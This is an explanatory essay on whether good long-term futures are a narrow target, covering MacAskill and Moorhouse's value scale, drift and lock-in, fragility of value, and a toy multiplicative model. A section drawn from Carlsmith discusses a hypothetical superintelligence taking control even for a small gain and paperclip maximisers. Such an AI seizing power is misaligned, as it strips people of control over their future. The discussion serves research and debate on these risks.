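# Whether good long-term futures are a narrow target that neither value drift nor value lock-in reaches

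## What is being asked, and how the value of a future is measured

The question of whether good long-term futures are a narrow target has two parts. The first is how many of the futures open to humanity, or to whatever beings come after it, would come close to the best one. The second is whether a society would reach such a future without trying to. Some people think that a civilisation which avoids catastrophe, grows very rich and leaves its members free has secured most of what matters. Others think that such a civilisation could still miss nearly all the value within its reach.

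In 2004 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that competition might breed out the traits that make future beings worth caring about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argued in 2009 that a future not shaped in detail by human values would contain almost nothing of worth. The philosopher William MacAskill devoted part of his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* to the danger that one set of values becomes permanent. In August 2025 he and Fin Moorhouse, both of the research organisation Forethought, brought these concerns together in a series of essays. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025) argues that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the value humanity could achieve. Their sequel, *Convergence and Compromise*, examines whether people would reach that range anyway.

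*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) compares two quantities. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, for example through extinction or permanent disempowerment. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid such a loss. If nearly every surviving future were close to the best, Flourishing would be near its ceiling, and most of the remaining gains would come from making survival more likely. If surviving futures typically fall far short of the best, there is more to gain from improving them. MacAskill believes they do fall far short, but he is unsure how much anyone can do to improve them, and he regards that doubt as the strongest argument against his own position.

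### The scale

Saying that one future is half as good as another requires a unit of value, and there is no obvious one. Moorhouse and MacAskill take theirs from decision theory, which measures how much better one outcome is than another by the risks worth taking to get it. They assign a value of 0 to extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. They assign a value of 1 to a best feasible future, which is one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of a well-informed probability distribution over how things could go. They deliberately keep this benchmark fixed. If it changed with humanity's prospects, improving every possible future would also raise the benchmark, and people would get no closer to it.

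Any other future F gets its number from a gamble. Let the gamble yield the best feasible future with probability p and extinction with probability 1 − p. For a future better than extinction and worse than the best, a gamble with p near 1 is better than having F for certain, and a gamble with p near 0 is worse. At some point in between, the two are equally good, and the value of F is the p at that point:

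v(F) = p, where [p: best feasible future; 1 − p: extinction] is exactly as good as F for certain.

A future that is as good as a 30% chance of the best future and a 70% chance of extinction has a value of 0.3. Futures worse than extinction have values below 0.

The method works only for moral views whose rankings meet four conditions. A view must be able to compare any two prospects (completeness) and must not rank them in a circle (transitivity). It must not treat any outcome as so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else (continuity). And its ranking of two prospects must stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third (independence). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a numerical scale can represent any ranking with these properties, and that only the zero and the unit are left to choose, as with a thermometer. Setting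 extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 fixes both.

Most of the argument uses two thresholds. A mostly-great future has at least 50% of the value of a best feasible future, and a near-best future, or eutopia (from the Greek for "good place"), has at least 90%. Crossing a threshold adds no extra value, so going from 45% to 55% is worth as much as going from 10% to 20%.

Each moral view has its own scale, so the same future can have very different values on different views. In one illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill give a happy, peaceful society confined to our solar system a value of 0.8 on views that cap how much value there can be, and 0.0001 on a view with no cap. They made up the figures for the example, but the dispute is about this kind of gap. They call a view fussy if few futures come close to the best on that view, and easygoing if many do.

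### Why the answer is not obvious

That society has a hundred billion people alive at any time, all of them happy, free to live as they like, and at peace, on an Earth whose nature has recovered. Most people would call this wonderful. If its value is below 0.5, a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is better than having it for certain. If its value is 0.01, even a 2% chance of the best future and a 98% chance of extinction is better. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this makes their conclusion unintuitive. On their view, people should prefer a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that would be superb in absolute terms.

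Some of the shock comes from hearing this as advice to take the gamble. MacAskill separates hoping for a gamble from choosing it, so a person can think the gamble more valuable and still think it very wrong to take large risks on behalf of other people. This answers the charge of recklessness, but many people will still deny that the coin toss is better, regardless of who tosses the coin. Anyone who denies that it is better is giving the wonderful future a score above 0.5.

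Because gambles define the scale, a person's caution about risk affects the scores they give. Two people might agree about how many lives each future holds and how well those lives go, and still score the futures differently, because one of them thinks the extra good of the best future is not worth a serious chance of losing everything. The intuition about the coin toss is therefore evidence for an easygoing view. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this evidence but argue that closer examination of the available theories of value outweighs it.

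A low score also sounds worse than it is. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online exchange with readers, Moorhouse warned that a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best may seem barren or hollow, even though it could be radically better than the present world. Its joy, freedom and discovery would be real. The scale compares futures with the best one, and the present world might sit very near the bottom even with all its pain removed.

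### Drift and lock-in

Value drift is a change that nobody chose in the values that shape a society. Suppose that some families save more than others, or have more children, because they care more about later generations. Given enough time, their descendants own most of the wealth or make up most of the population, and their outlook governs public life, though nobody was persuaded of it or voted for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss this case as a possible route to more altruistic values, so drift need not make things worse. The case counts as drift because evolutionary forces produce the outcome and people's deliberation has little to do with it.

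Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values, or one way of deciding, becomes fixed for a very long time. For example, the first generation with the power to do so might write its moral opinions into a constitution and have it enforced by AI systems that no later government can overrule. Its grandchildren might come to think those opinions badly wrong but be unable to change the constitution. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill lists institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence among the mechanisms for lock-in, along with a global concentration of power, the widespread settlement of space and the first immortal beings. He thinks it fairly likely that people will develop such mechanisms within present lifetimes, though he is not very confident.

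*Here Are The Pathways*, a post on how lock-in might come about, uses "lock-in" to mean features of the world, typically negative ones, that stay stable for centuries or longer. A neutral sense suits this question better, because one disputed proposal is to lock in values that people today believe are good.

Drift can end in lock-in if competition selects an outlook and the winners then make it permanent. A society can also avoid both, when its values change because its members argue, learn and change their minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe both dangers in a passage on how a society might try to avoid moral error. The society might preserve the values of the early twenty-first century and forgo everything longer reflection would have taught it, or its values might lose their connection to human ones, "drifting into worthlessness".

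### Aiming at the good as such

The essays rely on a distinction between two ways of wanting to do good, which the Forethought essay on convergence illustrates with a woman called Alice. Alice may want to help the poor, fight racism or support a friend, and may believe that doing so is best. If she would carry on unchanged after learning that something else was best, she is attached to that particular aim, which philosophers call aiming at the good *de re*. If she would switch, she wants, at least in part, to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, and so has a reason to find out what it is. Philosophers call this aiming at the good *de dicto*.

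Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that academic philosophers find this motive implausibly "fetishistic", on the view that a decent person should care about friends and strangers but not also about goodness itself. They reply that the motive matters if the target is narrow, because a society in which nobody had it could reach the best futures only by coincidence.

The definition of the target also depends on this distinction. A moral view counts as fussy, and the target as narrow, if mostly-great futures are very unlikely (say, under 1%) across the range of ways the future could go if humanity survives and people aim at the good as such no harder than they do today. People may still reach a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal make a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to build them.

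Wings evolved in animals more than once without anyone designing them. A process without a purpose can hit a small target when it favors something about that target, as natural selection favored flight because it helped animals leave more offspring. So to show that a drifting society would miss a narrow target, we also need a claim about what competition rewards.

### Three ways of reaching an island

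Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the search for a mostly-great future to an expedition sailing for an uninhabited island. If the island is large, conspicuous and close to port, most courses lead to it and no one needs to steer well. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this the easy eutopia view.

If a good future is a narrow target, reaching it is like sailing to a small and distant island, which takes good navigation. The counterpart of navigation is moral convergence, in which most people with power come to hold the same accurate moral view and are motivated to act on it. The essays call the full version WAM-convergence, for widespread, accurate and motivational.

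Or the crew could send out small boats, so that the expedition succeeds even if most people aboard never land. In this scenario, only a minority finds the right view and acts on it, but that minority gets most of what it wants through moral trade, an exchange between parties with different moral views that each thinks makes the world better. The scenario includes minorities as small as about one person in a million, or some 8,000 people today.

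One reader in the discussion thread objected to the whole picture. He compared society to a ship already moving through a sea with better and worse regions, and thought the sensible project was to improve the ship so that it tends towards better water. Since the authors themselves doubt that navigation or small boats will succeed, he asked why anyone should steer for an island they will probably miss when a good and stable region might be within reach. This is a fair objection to the metaphor, but less so to the scale behind it, on which any gain of 0.1 counts the same whether or not the ship ever lands. MacAskill also warns against committing to any particular vision of an ideal society, because people have almost no idea what the best futures look like. He prioritises reaching what he calls viatopia, a state from which society could guide itself to a near-best future, and that is close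 to improving the ship. The two still disagree about when to stop, since the reader's picture would let society settle in a pleasant region that holds a thousandth of the attainable value, while MacAskill would want it to move on.

### The argument in four premises

The case against both drift and lock-in can be put in four steps.

1. The target is narrow. Unless people deliberately try to bring about what is best, a mostly-great future is very unlikely, even for a society that survives, prospers and stays free.
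2. Drift does not aim at the target. Competition and selection favour values that help their holders to grow, win or last, and there is no general reason for those to be the best values.
3. Freezing present values keeps present errors. Most people since the rise of agriculture have lived amid slavery, the subjugation of women or comparable wrongs, often without recognising them as wrongs, and it would be surprising if the present generation were the first to be free of such mistakes.
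4. Convergence and compromise probably do not suffice. Reflection may take people to different conclusions or leave them unmoved, and concentrated power or threats may spoil the gains from trade.

If all four steps hold, a future that avoids catastrophe will most likely fall well short of mostly-great. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue for the first and last steps at length. They mention drift and early lock-in mainly as "blockers", things that could keep a society from a mostly-great future even if its members would have agreed on what to aim for in better conditions.

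Without the first step, the second and third lose most of their force, because if good futures were a broad target, a drifting society might well reach one and a locked-in society might already be in one. The fourth step is the most tentative, and a critic can accept the first three and still expect things to go well. It is also where MacAskill's view changed most. In 2022 he put the expected value of a surviving future below 1% of what it might be, and he raised his estimate to 5–10% after working through the arguments about convergence and trade.

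### What the argument takes for granted

MacAskill says the series needs neither consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends wholly on the value of its outcomes, nor moral realism, the view that there are facts about value independent of what anyone thinks. He is right about consequentialism, because a person can accept the scale's ranking of outcomes while believing that promises, rights or duties to people now alive forbid some ways of reaching better ones. As for realism, he suggests that where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an anti-realist can speak of the preferences he or she would have after some ideal process of reflection. This keeps the question meaningful for both but does not guarantee them the same answer, and MacAskill grants that the choice between realism and anti-realism may affect how likely convergence is.

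The argument depends more on the assumption that the value of a future can be measured. Moorhouse and MacAskill call completeness, the requirement that a view can compare any two prospects, a very substantive assumption, and they set aside views that fail it. They also think that most people today probably have no ranking of futures regular enough to represent on a numerical scale. If someone finds a quiet pastoral world and a galaxy of digital minds incomparable, there may be no p at which they value the gamble and the certain outcome equally, and it has no clear meaning to say that one world achieves less than half the value of the other.

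## Two claims called the fragility of value

The first premise, that good futures are a narrow target, resembles an older idea called "the fragility of value". Writers use the phrase for two different claims. One is that if two agents have slightly different values, and each has enough power to remake the world, the world one of them makes will be nearly worthless to the other. An agent here is anything that pursues goals, such as a person, a government or an AI system. The other claim is about outcomes, and is that a future can go right in almost every way and still lose most of its value through a single flaw, whatever caused the flaw.

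People can accept either claim and reject the other, but the best-known text on the subject makes both at once.

### Yudkowsky's missing values

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued for a future shaped by human values. The values he thought it must inherit include what he called metamorals, the standards by which people criticise and revise their moral opinions. He would still have welcomed a galaxy of strange beings who trade unimaginable goods and enjoy experiences he could not begin to understand. But he thought such a galaxy would come about only if someone valued variety and strangeness enough to create it, and he expected the future to be dull otherwise.

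He illustrated this with minds that each lack one human value. The first has nearly all of them but does not get bored. Given enough power, it finds the best experience it can and spends the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience, over and over and over again". Another wants the feelings that people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made a discovery, fallen in love or helped a friend without having done so. A third places no value on conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is conscious to enjoy. Yudkowsky was unsure whether this last kind of mind is possible. He claimed that there is more than one human value whose loss would ruin the future, but not that this is true of every human value.

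One objection is that any capable mind should become bored with repetition, because an agent that never tries anything new gets stuck. Yudkowsky replied that most agents have reason to explore only while exploring is useful. Once they have tried enough alternatives, the efficient policy is to repeat the best one. Human boredom still demands novelty after that point, and he saw this as an accident of how evolution built people. His reply is strongest for an agent whose surroundings have stopped changing. Where rivals or new problems keep appearing, exploration may remain useful, though an agent that explores for advantage need not enjoy what it finds.

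Yudkowsky thought some human values matter more than others. *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of qualities, and he thought that losing any one of them would destroy most of the future's expected value. He added that if an alien species had evolved just these few, humans might want to be its friends. He also called making such lists a fool's errand because human nature is so complicated. Still, his list suggests that very different minds could create a worthwhile future if they shared the right few values with us.

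In all these examples, the world is flawed because the mind that runs it is flawed. But a world could have the same flaws without such a mind. A world of endless repetition would be just as dull if it had come about through fashion, law or accident.

### Why a small difference might grow

In *An even deeper atheism*, an essay on how far people can trust one another's values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a general argument behind the examples. The closest he finds is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Suppose an agent's values are nearly right, so that the options it ranks highest in ordinary life really are good. With vast power, the agent can search a much larger range of possible worlds, and over that range its ranking may be unrelated to real value. If so, its favourite world should be about as good as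 a random one, and Yudkowsky thinks a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing.

A person who values both happiness and variety and a person who values only happiness would agree about most choices today, because people who do the same thing every day usually grow unhappy. If they could design minds from scratch, the one who values only happiness might fill the universe with copies of one blissful moment, and the other would think the universe had been wasted.

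The argument depends on what "slightly different" means. Let u(x) be the true value of a possible world x, let w(x) be the value a mistaken agent gives it, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε in any possible world. Let a be the world the agent likes best, and b the world that is truly best. Then

u(a) ≥ w(a) − ε ≥ w(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε.

If the agent's estimate of a world's value is never wrong by more than ε, its choice is at most 2ε worse than the best. For example, if the best possible world has a value of 1 and ε is 0.05, the agent's choice is worth at least 0.9, which makes it a near-best future. This is true however powerful the agent is and however hard it searches.

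So the danger comes from values that match in familiar cases and differ enormously in unfamiliar ones. The mind without boredom, for example, lacks only one human value, but it gives the highest possible score to a world that most people would score near zero. Yudkowsky has also suggested that if someone began to alter an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI built from it would fall rapidly. That may be true of some alterations, but a small change in a definition can have large effects or none, and we can't tell from the general argument which to expect. Carlsmith similarly objects that someone still has to explain when and why slightly wrong values stop tracking the right ones.

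### Which versions Carlsmith accepts

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, divides the claim about agents into several parts. He uses "value fragility" to mean that if two agents have slightly different values on reflection, a future that one optimises intensely will by default be quite low in value for the other. An agent's values on reflection are those it would endorse after thinking them through and resolving any contradictions. Carlsmith thinks the notion of values on reflection has fairly serious problems but sets them aside.

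He distinguishes this thesis from another, that people who start with slightly different desires and convictions will end up with different values after reflection. One can be true without the other. Many starting points might lead to the same values, even if any two sets of values that did differ would lead to very different worlds. A person has reason to fear a future built by almost anyone else only if both are true.

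Carlsmith's best guess is that the thesis about reflection is false. He expects that small variations on a single person would often end up with the same values, though this is little evidence that two people from different cultures would. He also would not be surprised if the futures that various people would think best on reflection were "pretty great" by his own standards. He offers this as a hazy impression from trying to imagine those futures, so it is weak evidence.

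Carlsmith also finds exceptions to value fragility. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist will be satisfied with a universe made by someone who wants as many as possible, though the reverse is not true. People who care mainly about preventing suffering can accept a universe of paperclips or rocks fairly calmly, because nothing in it suffers. And if an agent cares to some extent about how things go by other people's standards, its favourite world will contain some of what they want. Carlsmith thinks nobody has yet worked out the conditions under which value fragility holds, but he does not conclude that it is generally false.

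His other doubts are about how agents would behave. The usual example is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. It cares only about outcomes, wants unlimited resources, and cares as much about the distant future as the present. Carlsmith treats each of these as a further assumption. A powerful agent might have rules it will not break, have short-term aims, or get 99% of what it wants from a very small share of the available resources. He thinks the argument needs something close to extreme optimisation, because agents with similar values tend to behave similarly when they pursue those values mildly. This is hard to see in the paperclip example because a paperclip maximiser's values are nowhere near human ones. A better test is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has a slightly odd idea of what those words mean.

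Carlsmith is least sure about worlds with many powerful agents. If they divided the universe and each optimised its own share, one part might fill with paperclips, another with staples and another with thumbtacks. To someone who values none of these, that is no better than paperclips everywhere. Many people feel that a balance of power would help even if nobody in it shared their values, perhaps because the agents would have to deal with one another. Carlsmith thinks this intuition deserves more work but knows of no strong argument for it.

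He also asks how value fragility contributes to the fear of AI takeover, which is his subject. If a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, has taken control with the wrong values, he thinks it quite reasonable to worry about what it will do. But value fragility is not needed to explain why it would take control. If a takeover were easy enough, an AI that expected to get 99% of what it wanted from a human-run world might still seize power for the last 1%. If a takeover were risky, fragility would matter from the AI's side, because an AI that expected to find a human future worthless would have more reason to take the risk.

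### Are human values so fragile?

Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with observing that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific ways for values to be slightly different. Each removes a whole value that most people think is important. The examples show that some small changes are disastrous, which is all that Yudkowsky's "single blow" claim requires, but they don't show that most small changes are.

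Another difficulty is that some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience for ever, or with living in a machine that creates pleasant illusions. If they would still think so on reflection, Yudkowsky's argument implies that, given enough power, they would be as dangerous to Carlsmith as a paperclip maximiser. The same problem could arise between people who agree about almost everything. Utilitarians who want to fill the universe with pleasure might define the best pleasure slightly differently, and each might think the others' universe worthless.

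Someone convinced by the general argument could accept this and trust nobody else with the future. Carlsmith instead takes it as a reason to question the argument. He believes, without proving it, that many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. He also warns that the assumption that humans would agree on reflection is convenient and that nobody has yet defended it properly. Still, the human case shows that Yudkowsky needs to explain why small differences would be disastrous between humans and machines but tolerable among humans.

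In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith offers a more practical reason for hope. Image-recognition systems can be fooled by pictures that would not fool a person, yet they may still be reliable enough to use, even on images unlike those in their training. He suggests that AI systems with strange motives might similarly behave well enough. But he also thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to stop an AI smarter than people from seeking power over them. And even if AIs with strange motives can be trusted to do their jobs, they may be a bad choice for deciding what the long-term future should be like.

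### Three cases

Suppose a woman who runs a small charity cares about happiness but sees no value in variety. She funds clinics and schools, and a director who also valued variety would make nearly the same grants. The claim about agents does not apply to her, because she cannot bring about the worlds that she and other people would value differently. She could do harm if she became very powerful. Her outlook could also do harm if it became common, since millions of people who did not care about variety might produce a uniform world through their separate choices without intending to.

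Suppose an agent with slightly wrong values controls nearly everything but sets aside 1% of all resources for others to use as they like. For someone who finds the other 99% worthless, the value of this future depends on how attainable value grows with resources. If it grows in proportion, the future is worth at most about 0.01 of the best attainable future. If a single flourishing planet is nearly as good as a future can be, it might be worth more than 0.9.

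A reader of Carlsmith's essay used a similar case to argue for optimism. The rest of humanity is vastly more powerful than any one selfish person and does not share his values, yet it does not kill him and take his property. Law, moral norms and respect for other people let him have a fairly good life by his own standards. This works because he wants little, and someone who wanted flourishing lives in every galaxy would do much worse under the same arrangement. Carlsmith also notes that generosity has limits, since a person might sincerely wish every ant well but never do anything for ants because other concerns are more urgent.

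In the third case nobody is in control and nobody pursues any one aim to extremes. A free and wealthy society owns digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers, as people now own software. These minds far outnumber biological people, and their lives are tolerable but much worse than they could be. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe this as one of many possible moral errors, and they point out that the loss would be serious even if the digital minds did not suffer. People might make the error because they held false beliefs, did not care, or lived under a political system that gave no influence to those who objected. The claim about agents does not explain what went wrong here, since no powerful optimiser was involved. If the welfare of digital minds matters as much as that of other people, most of the attainable value has still been lost.

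### Which claim the narrow target needs

The third case is the kind that matters for the 2025 argument, because Moorhouse and MacAskill are concerned with flaws that a society could easily introduce by accident. Their definition of a narrow target does not assume that anyone pursues a mistaken goal with extreme power. Their claim is weaker than Yudkowsky's in one respect, since a future that misses the target can still be wonderful and worth 0.4. But Yudkowsky warned about futures that lose touch with human values, and Moorhouse and MacAskill make the stronger claim that people who keep their human values could also lose most of the possible value.

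It is therefore not enough to show that the claim about agents is false. Even if every powerful agent were considerate, or pursued its goals only mildly, a society with no powerful agent could still mistreat its digital minds. Conversely, the claim about agents could be true and the other claim false. On a very easygoing moral view, any free and prosperous society might count as near-best, but a paperclip maximiser could still destroy it.

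Some objections do count against both claims. On some moral views, a missing value makes the future only slightly worse, so neither a slightly mistaken agent nor a careless society would lose much. To refute the claim about outcomes, a critic has to defend a view of that kind, or explain why a free society would avoid the serious errors or correct them.

The claim about agents matters again at the fourth step of the argument, on whether people who try to find the right values would reach a good future. If slightly wrong values lead to nearly the same world as the right ones, people would only need to agree roughly on what is good and act on it. Otherwise, people sincerely trying to do what is best could still miss most of the value by getting one thing wrong.

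## How a rich and free society could still miss most of its possible value

The case that a society could lose most of its value by accident begins with existing societies. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives two reasons to think that our own society is unknowingly guilty of serious, large-scale wrongdoing. The first is that most other societies have been guilty of it, so ours probably is too. The Romans, for example, were rightly proud of having abolished human sacrifice, but they still kept slaves and crucified people. The second is that a society can go wrong in so many separate ways that ours has probably not avoided them all, even if no single suspected wrong seems very likely.

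Linch (2019) puts numbers on the second reason in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe (Summary)*, an outline of the paper. If we are 95% likely to be right on each of 15 major issues, the chance that we are right on all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. Linch notes that this assumes the issues are independent. If societies that get one issue right tend to get the others right too, the chance is higher, reaching 95% if getting one right always means getting all of them right. But 95% confidence on every major issue seems too high, and 15 seems too few issues.

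A society can't escape the problem by being cautious, because avoiding one possible wrong sometimes means risking another. If abortion is a grave wrong, permitting it is a catastrophe, but if it isn't, forbidding it deprives women of their freedom for no good reason.

Moorhouse and MacAskill borrow the phrase "moral catastrophe" but use it to mean a large loss of value, whether or not many people share responsibility for it. They think today's world is a moral catastrophe on most moral views, though for different reasons. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases every year, environmentalists to the loss of species, and socialists to extreme inequality. People who regard abortion as killing count over 70 million deaths a year, more than a hundred times the number from homicide. Moorhouse and MacAskill's own main example is animal farming, in which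 tens of billions of animals live in misery every year. This suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far.

This is good evidence that people can overlook serious flaws, but it doesn't show that good futures are a narrow target. A society can do serious wrong and still achieve more than half of the value available to it. Some of today's wrongs might also disappear as people grow richer, for example if cheap substitutes replaced farmed meat. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that someone can think the present is bad and still expect the near future to be good. Similarly, a patient who is happy apart from severe chronic pain may need only one cure to have a close to ideal life.

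### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill examine the future an optimist hopes for, which they call common-sense utopia. It is the happy, free and peaceful society of a hundred billion people from the discussion of the scale. Its members can live on Earth or elsewhere and choose among many cultures. Science advances without endangering the world, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. A person who wants people to live as they choose, and is not too concerned about what they choose, will think this future at least mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill call that outlook easygoing liberalism.

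In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary they posted for discussion, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) prefer this society to a gamble on the best future, but they distrust that preference, partly because so much could be wrong with the society without its members noticing.

### How many people, and how long they live

A common-sense utopia may be far too small. A galaxy of flourishing people could be billions of times more valuable than a future confined to our solar system. But a larger society does not make its existing members better off, so few of them would demand one. Staying small is a serious loss only on views that keep giving weight to additional happy lives, such as linear views.

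Population ethics, a branch of philosophy, has several standards for comparing populations of different sizes. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of its members' wellbeing. Critical-level views count how far each person's wellbeing is above some positive level, and subtract the shortfall of anyone below it. Variable-value views combine the total and the average.

Suppose the same resources could support either 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each or 10 trillion people with a wellbeing of 10 each. On the total view, the larger population is worth ten times as much. On a critical-level view with the level set at 20, the smaller population is worth 8 trillion and the larger one is worth minus 100 trillion. A society that drifted into the smaller population would lose nine-tenths of the possible value if the total view is right, and one that drifted into the larger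 population would end up much worse than extinct if the critical-level view is right.

Length of life raises the same difficulty. If a life twice as long is less than twice as good, the total view favours many shorter lives over a few extremely long ones. But many digital beings might exist only to perform one task before their owners shut them down. On a critical-level view, a future full of such brief lives could have negative value even if every one of them was happy. Philosophers have also proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy all of several conditions that each seem obvious, so more wealth will not make the right answer clear.

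### Digital beings

Moorhouse and MacAskill think a society that owns digital minds as software could go wrong in other ways besides giving them worse lives than they could have had. If death is bad in itself, and a digital being dies when someone stops running it or alters it enough, such a society could cause death on an enormous scale. It may also be wrong to own a being with moral status, even one that enjoys its life and wants to do its work.

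Giving digital beings full rights brings the opposite risk. Their population could grow much faster than the human one, so if each had a vote, they would soon be a large majority and control most of how society is run. If human values are distinctively important, almost everything worthwhile might then disappear.

Many people will reject that premise. If minds matter equally whatever they are made of, a digital majority is a loss only if it has bad values. A society could also choose something between owning digital beings and giving them equal votes, such as legal protection from harm without a vote. But if digital beings are owed a say in how they are governed, this would wrong them too, and the society would have to choose before anyone knew which view was right.

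### What makes a life go well

Philosophers have three main accounts of wellbeing. Hedonists think it depends only on how good or bad a person's conscious experiences are. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. Preference-satisfactionists think people do well when they get what they want.

These accounts lead to similar choices today. Money, schooling and health care help people on all three, and the things on the objective list usually make people happier. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this agreement is an accident of present conditions. They compare the accounts to curves that pass through the same few points but diverge widely elsewhere. Carlsmith has a similar worry about agents whose values match in familiar cases and differ in unfamiliar ones, but the people who disagree about these accounts may all be decent and well informed.

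A civilisation that can design new kinds of minds will have to make choices on which theories of wellbeing disagree. It might create "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss with no autonomy or growth. On an objective-list theory, that future could lack almost everything of value. It might instead fill the future with lives of friendship, striving and discovery. If conscious experience is all that matters, that choice could waste vast resources that would have produced much more happiness in the machines.

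### Who gets the stars

Moorhouse and MacAskill think people or their machines will probably settle other star systems if humanity survives. This could begin within years or decades if AI makes industry grow explosively. They expect early settlers to claim essentially all the resources that will ever be available, perhaps because a settled solar system is easier to defend than to attack. A mistake in dividing those resources would therefore be hard to undo.

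If resources in space went to whoever claimed them first, the people most willing and able to grab them might end up with nearly all of them, and moral diversity could suffer. If everyone alive at the time got an equal share, with little scope for trade, large amounts would go to people who had no use for them, wasted them or used them harmfully. Some environmentalists, and some people who care mainly about preventing suffering, might consider any widespread settlement of space a catastrophe and want to keep most of the universe as a nature preserve. Others think a planet of flourishing people is better than a barren one, and in their view such a preserve would lose almost all possible value.

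Unlike the other mistakes, this one could happen even if everyone had sound values. They might all agree to a bad rule because each hoped to gain from it.

### The rest of the list

Moorhouse and MacAskill briefly name other possible mistakes. A society might tolerate some suffering for the sake of autonomy when suffering should weigh far more heavily. It might ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. It might fill the world with copies of one excellent life when variety matters, or allow extreme inequality between enhanced and unenhanced people that is bad in itself.

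The more esoteric entries include failing to engage in acausal trade, a proposed kind of cooperation between civilisations that cannot communicate but can reason about each other's choices. Others involve the possibility that we live in a simulation, or the ethics of infinite amounts of value.

They also worry that future people might care less about later years simply because they are later. Suppose a policy makes 2101 better by some amount, and makes every year from 2300 to a million years from now worse by half that amount. Someone who discounts each successive year by 2% would accept the policy, because the discounted losses come to less than half of the gain. Without discounting, the losses are about 500,000 times the gain. (Moorhouse and MacAskill start the losses in 2250, which is slightly too early for the arithmetic to work at 2%.)

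A society obsessed with avoiding moral error might become so meddling and risk-averse that it stifles the freedom and openness that moral progress needs.

Hardly any single moral view treats every item on the list as important, so the list's length can mislead. A hedonist who adds up happiness will care about population size and the kinds of minds people create, but about inequality and the ownership of digital beings only as far as they affect experience. An easygoing liberal may not care much about most of the items. The list is good evidence that we do not know which view is right and that a society could easily follow the wrong one, but it is weaker evidence that mostly-great futures are rare on any particular view.

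Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a psychological explanation for why people expect less trouble than this. People often think one more thing would make their lives nearly ideal, then change their minds once they get it. Similarly, a society might reach the future it had thought near-best, get used to it, and see how much better things could be. This explains some overconfidence, but people who have grown used to a good thing may also undervalue it, so their later dissatisfaction does not prove that their first estimate was too high. And a flawed society might feel no dissatisfaction at all, since its members could engineer themselves and their children to be content with it.

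### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that one flaw could remove most of a future's value, because that value may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A world of happy, free people who were all clones would score well on happiness and autonomy but badly on diversity, so the product would be low. For example, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02.

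The toy model draws each factor independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but a future's value is the product of its factors, so with N factors the mean value is 2⁻ᴺ. With five factors the mean is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of about 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile about 0.48.

They call the 99.9th-percentile future the best feasible one here, but elsewhere in the essay they define it by the 99.99th percentile. The difference matters. With five factors, the probability that the product exceeds a given number x is

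P(V > x) = 1 − x(1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24), where L = ln(1/x).

The 99.99th percentile is therefore about 0.64, and a mostly-great future needs a product of at least 0.32. About 0.6% of futures reach that threshold, which is below the 1% that Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest as the cutoff for a narrow target. If the benchmark were the 99.9th percentile, the threshold would fall to 0.24 and about 1.6% of futures would reach it, so the target would not quite count as narrow.

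Dividing the mean by 0.64 gives an expected value of about 5% of the best feasible future. This is at the low end of MacAskill's estimate of 5–10%, but he also considered convergence and trade, which the model leaves out.

Hedging can also produce the figure of 1/32. Suppose five moral questions have two plausible answers each, and a cautious society divides its resources evenly between the answers to every question. Half of the resources go to the right answer on any one question, but only 1/32 go to uses that are right on all five.

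### Changing the assumptions

The result depends on how the factors combine, how far they can fall, and whether they tend to rise and fall together. The table varies these one at a time, always with five factors. In the second and third columns, 1 means a perfect score on every factor.

| How the factors behave | Mean value | Best feasible future (99.99th percentile) | Share of futures that are mostly great |
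|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent, each between 0 and 1 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Multiplied, perfectly correlated, between 0 and 1 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 13% |
| Multiplied, independent, each between 0.5 and 1 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 8% |
| Multiplied, independent, each between 0.8 and 1 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 95% |
| Averaged, independent, each between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 62% |

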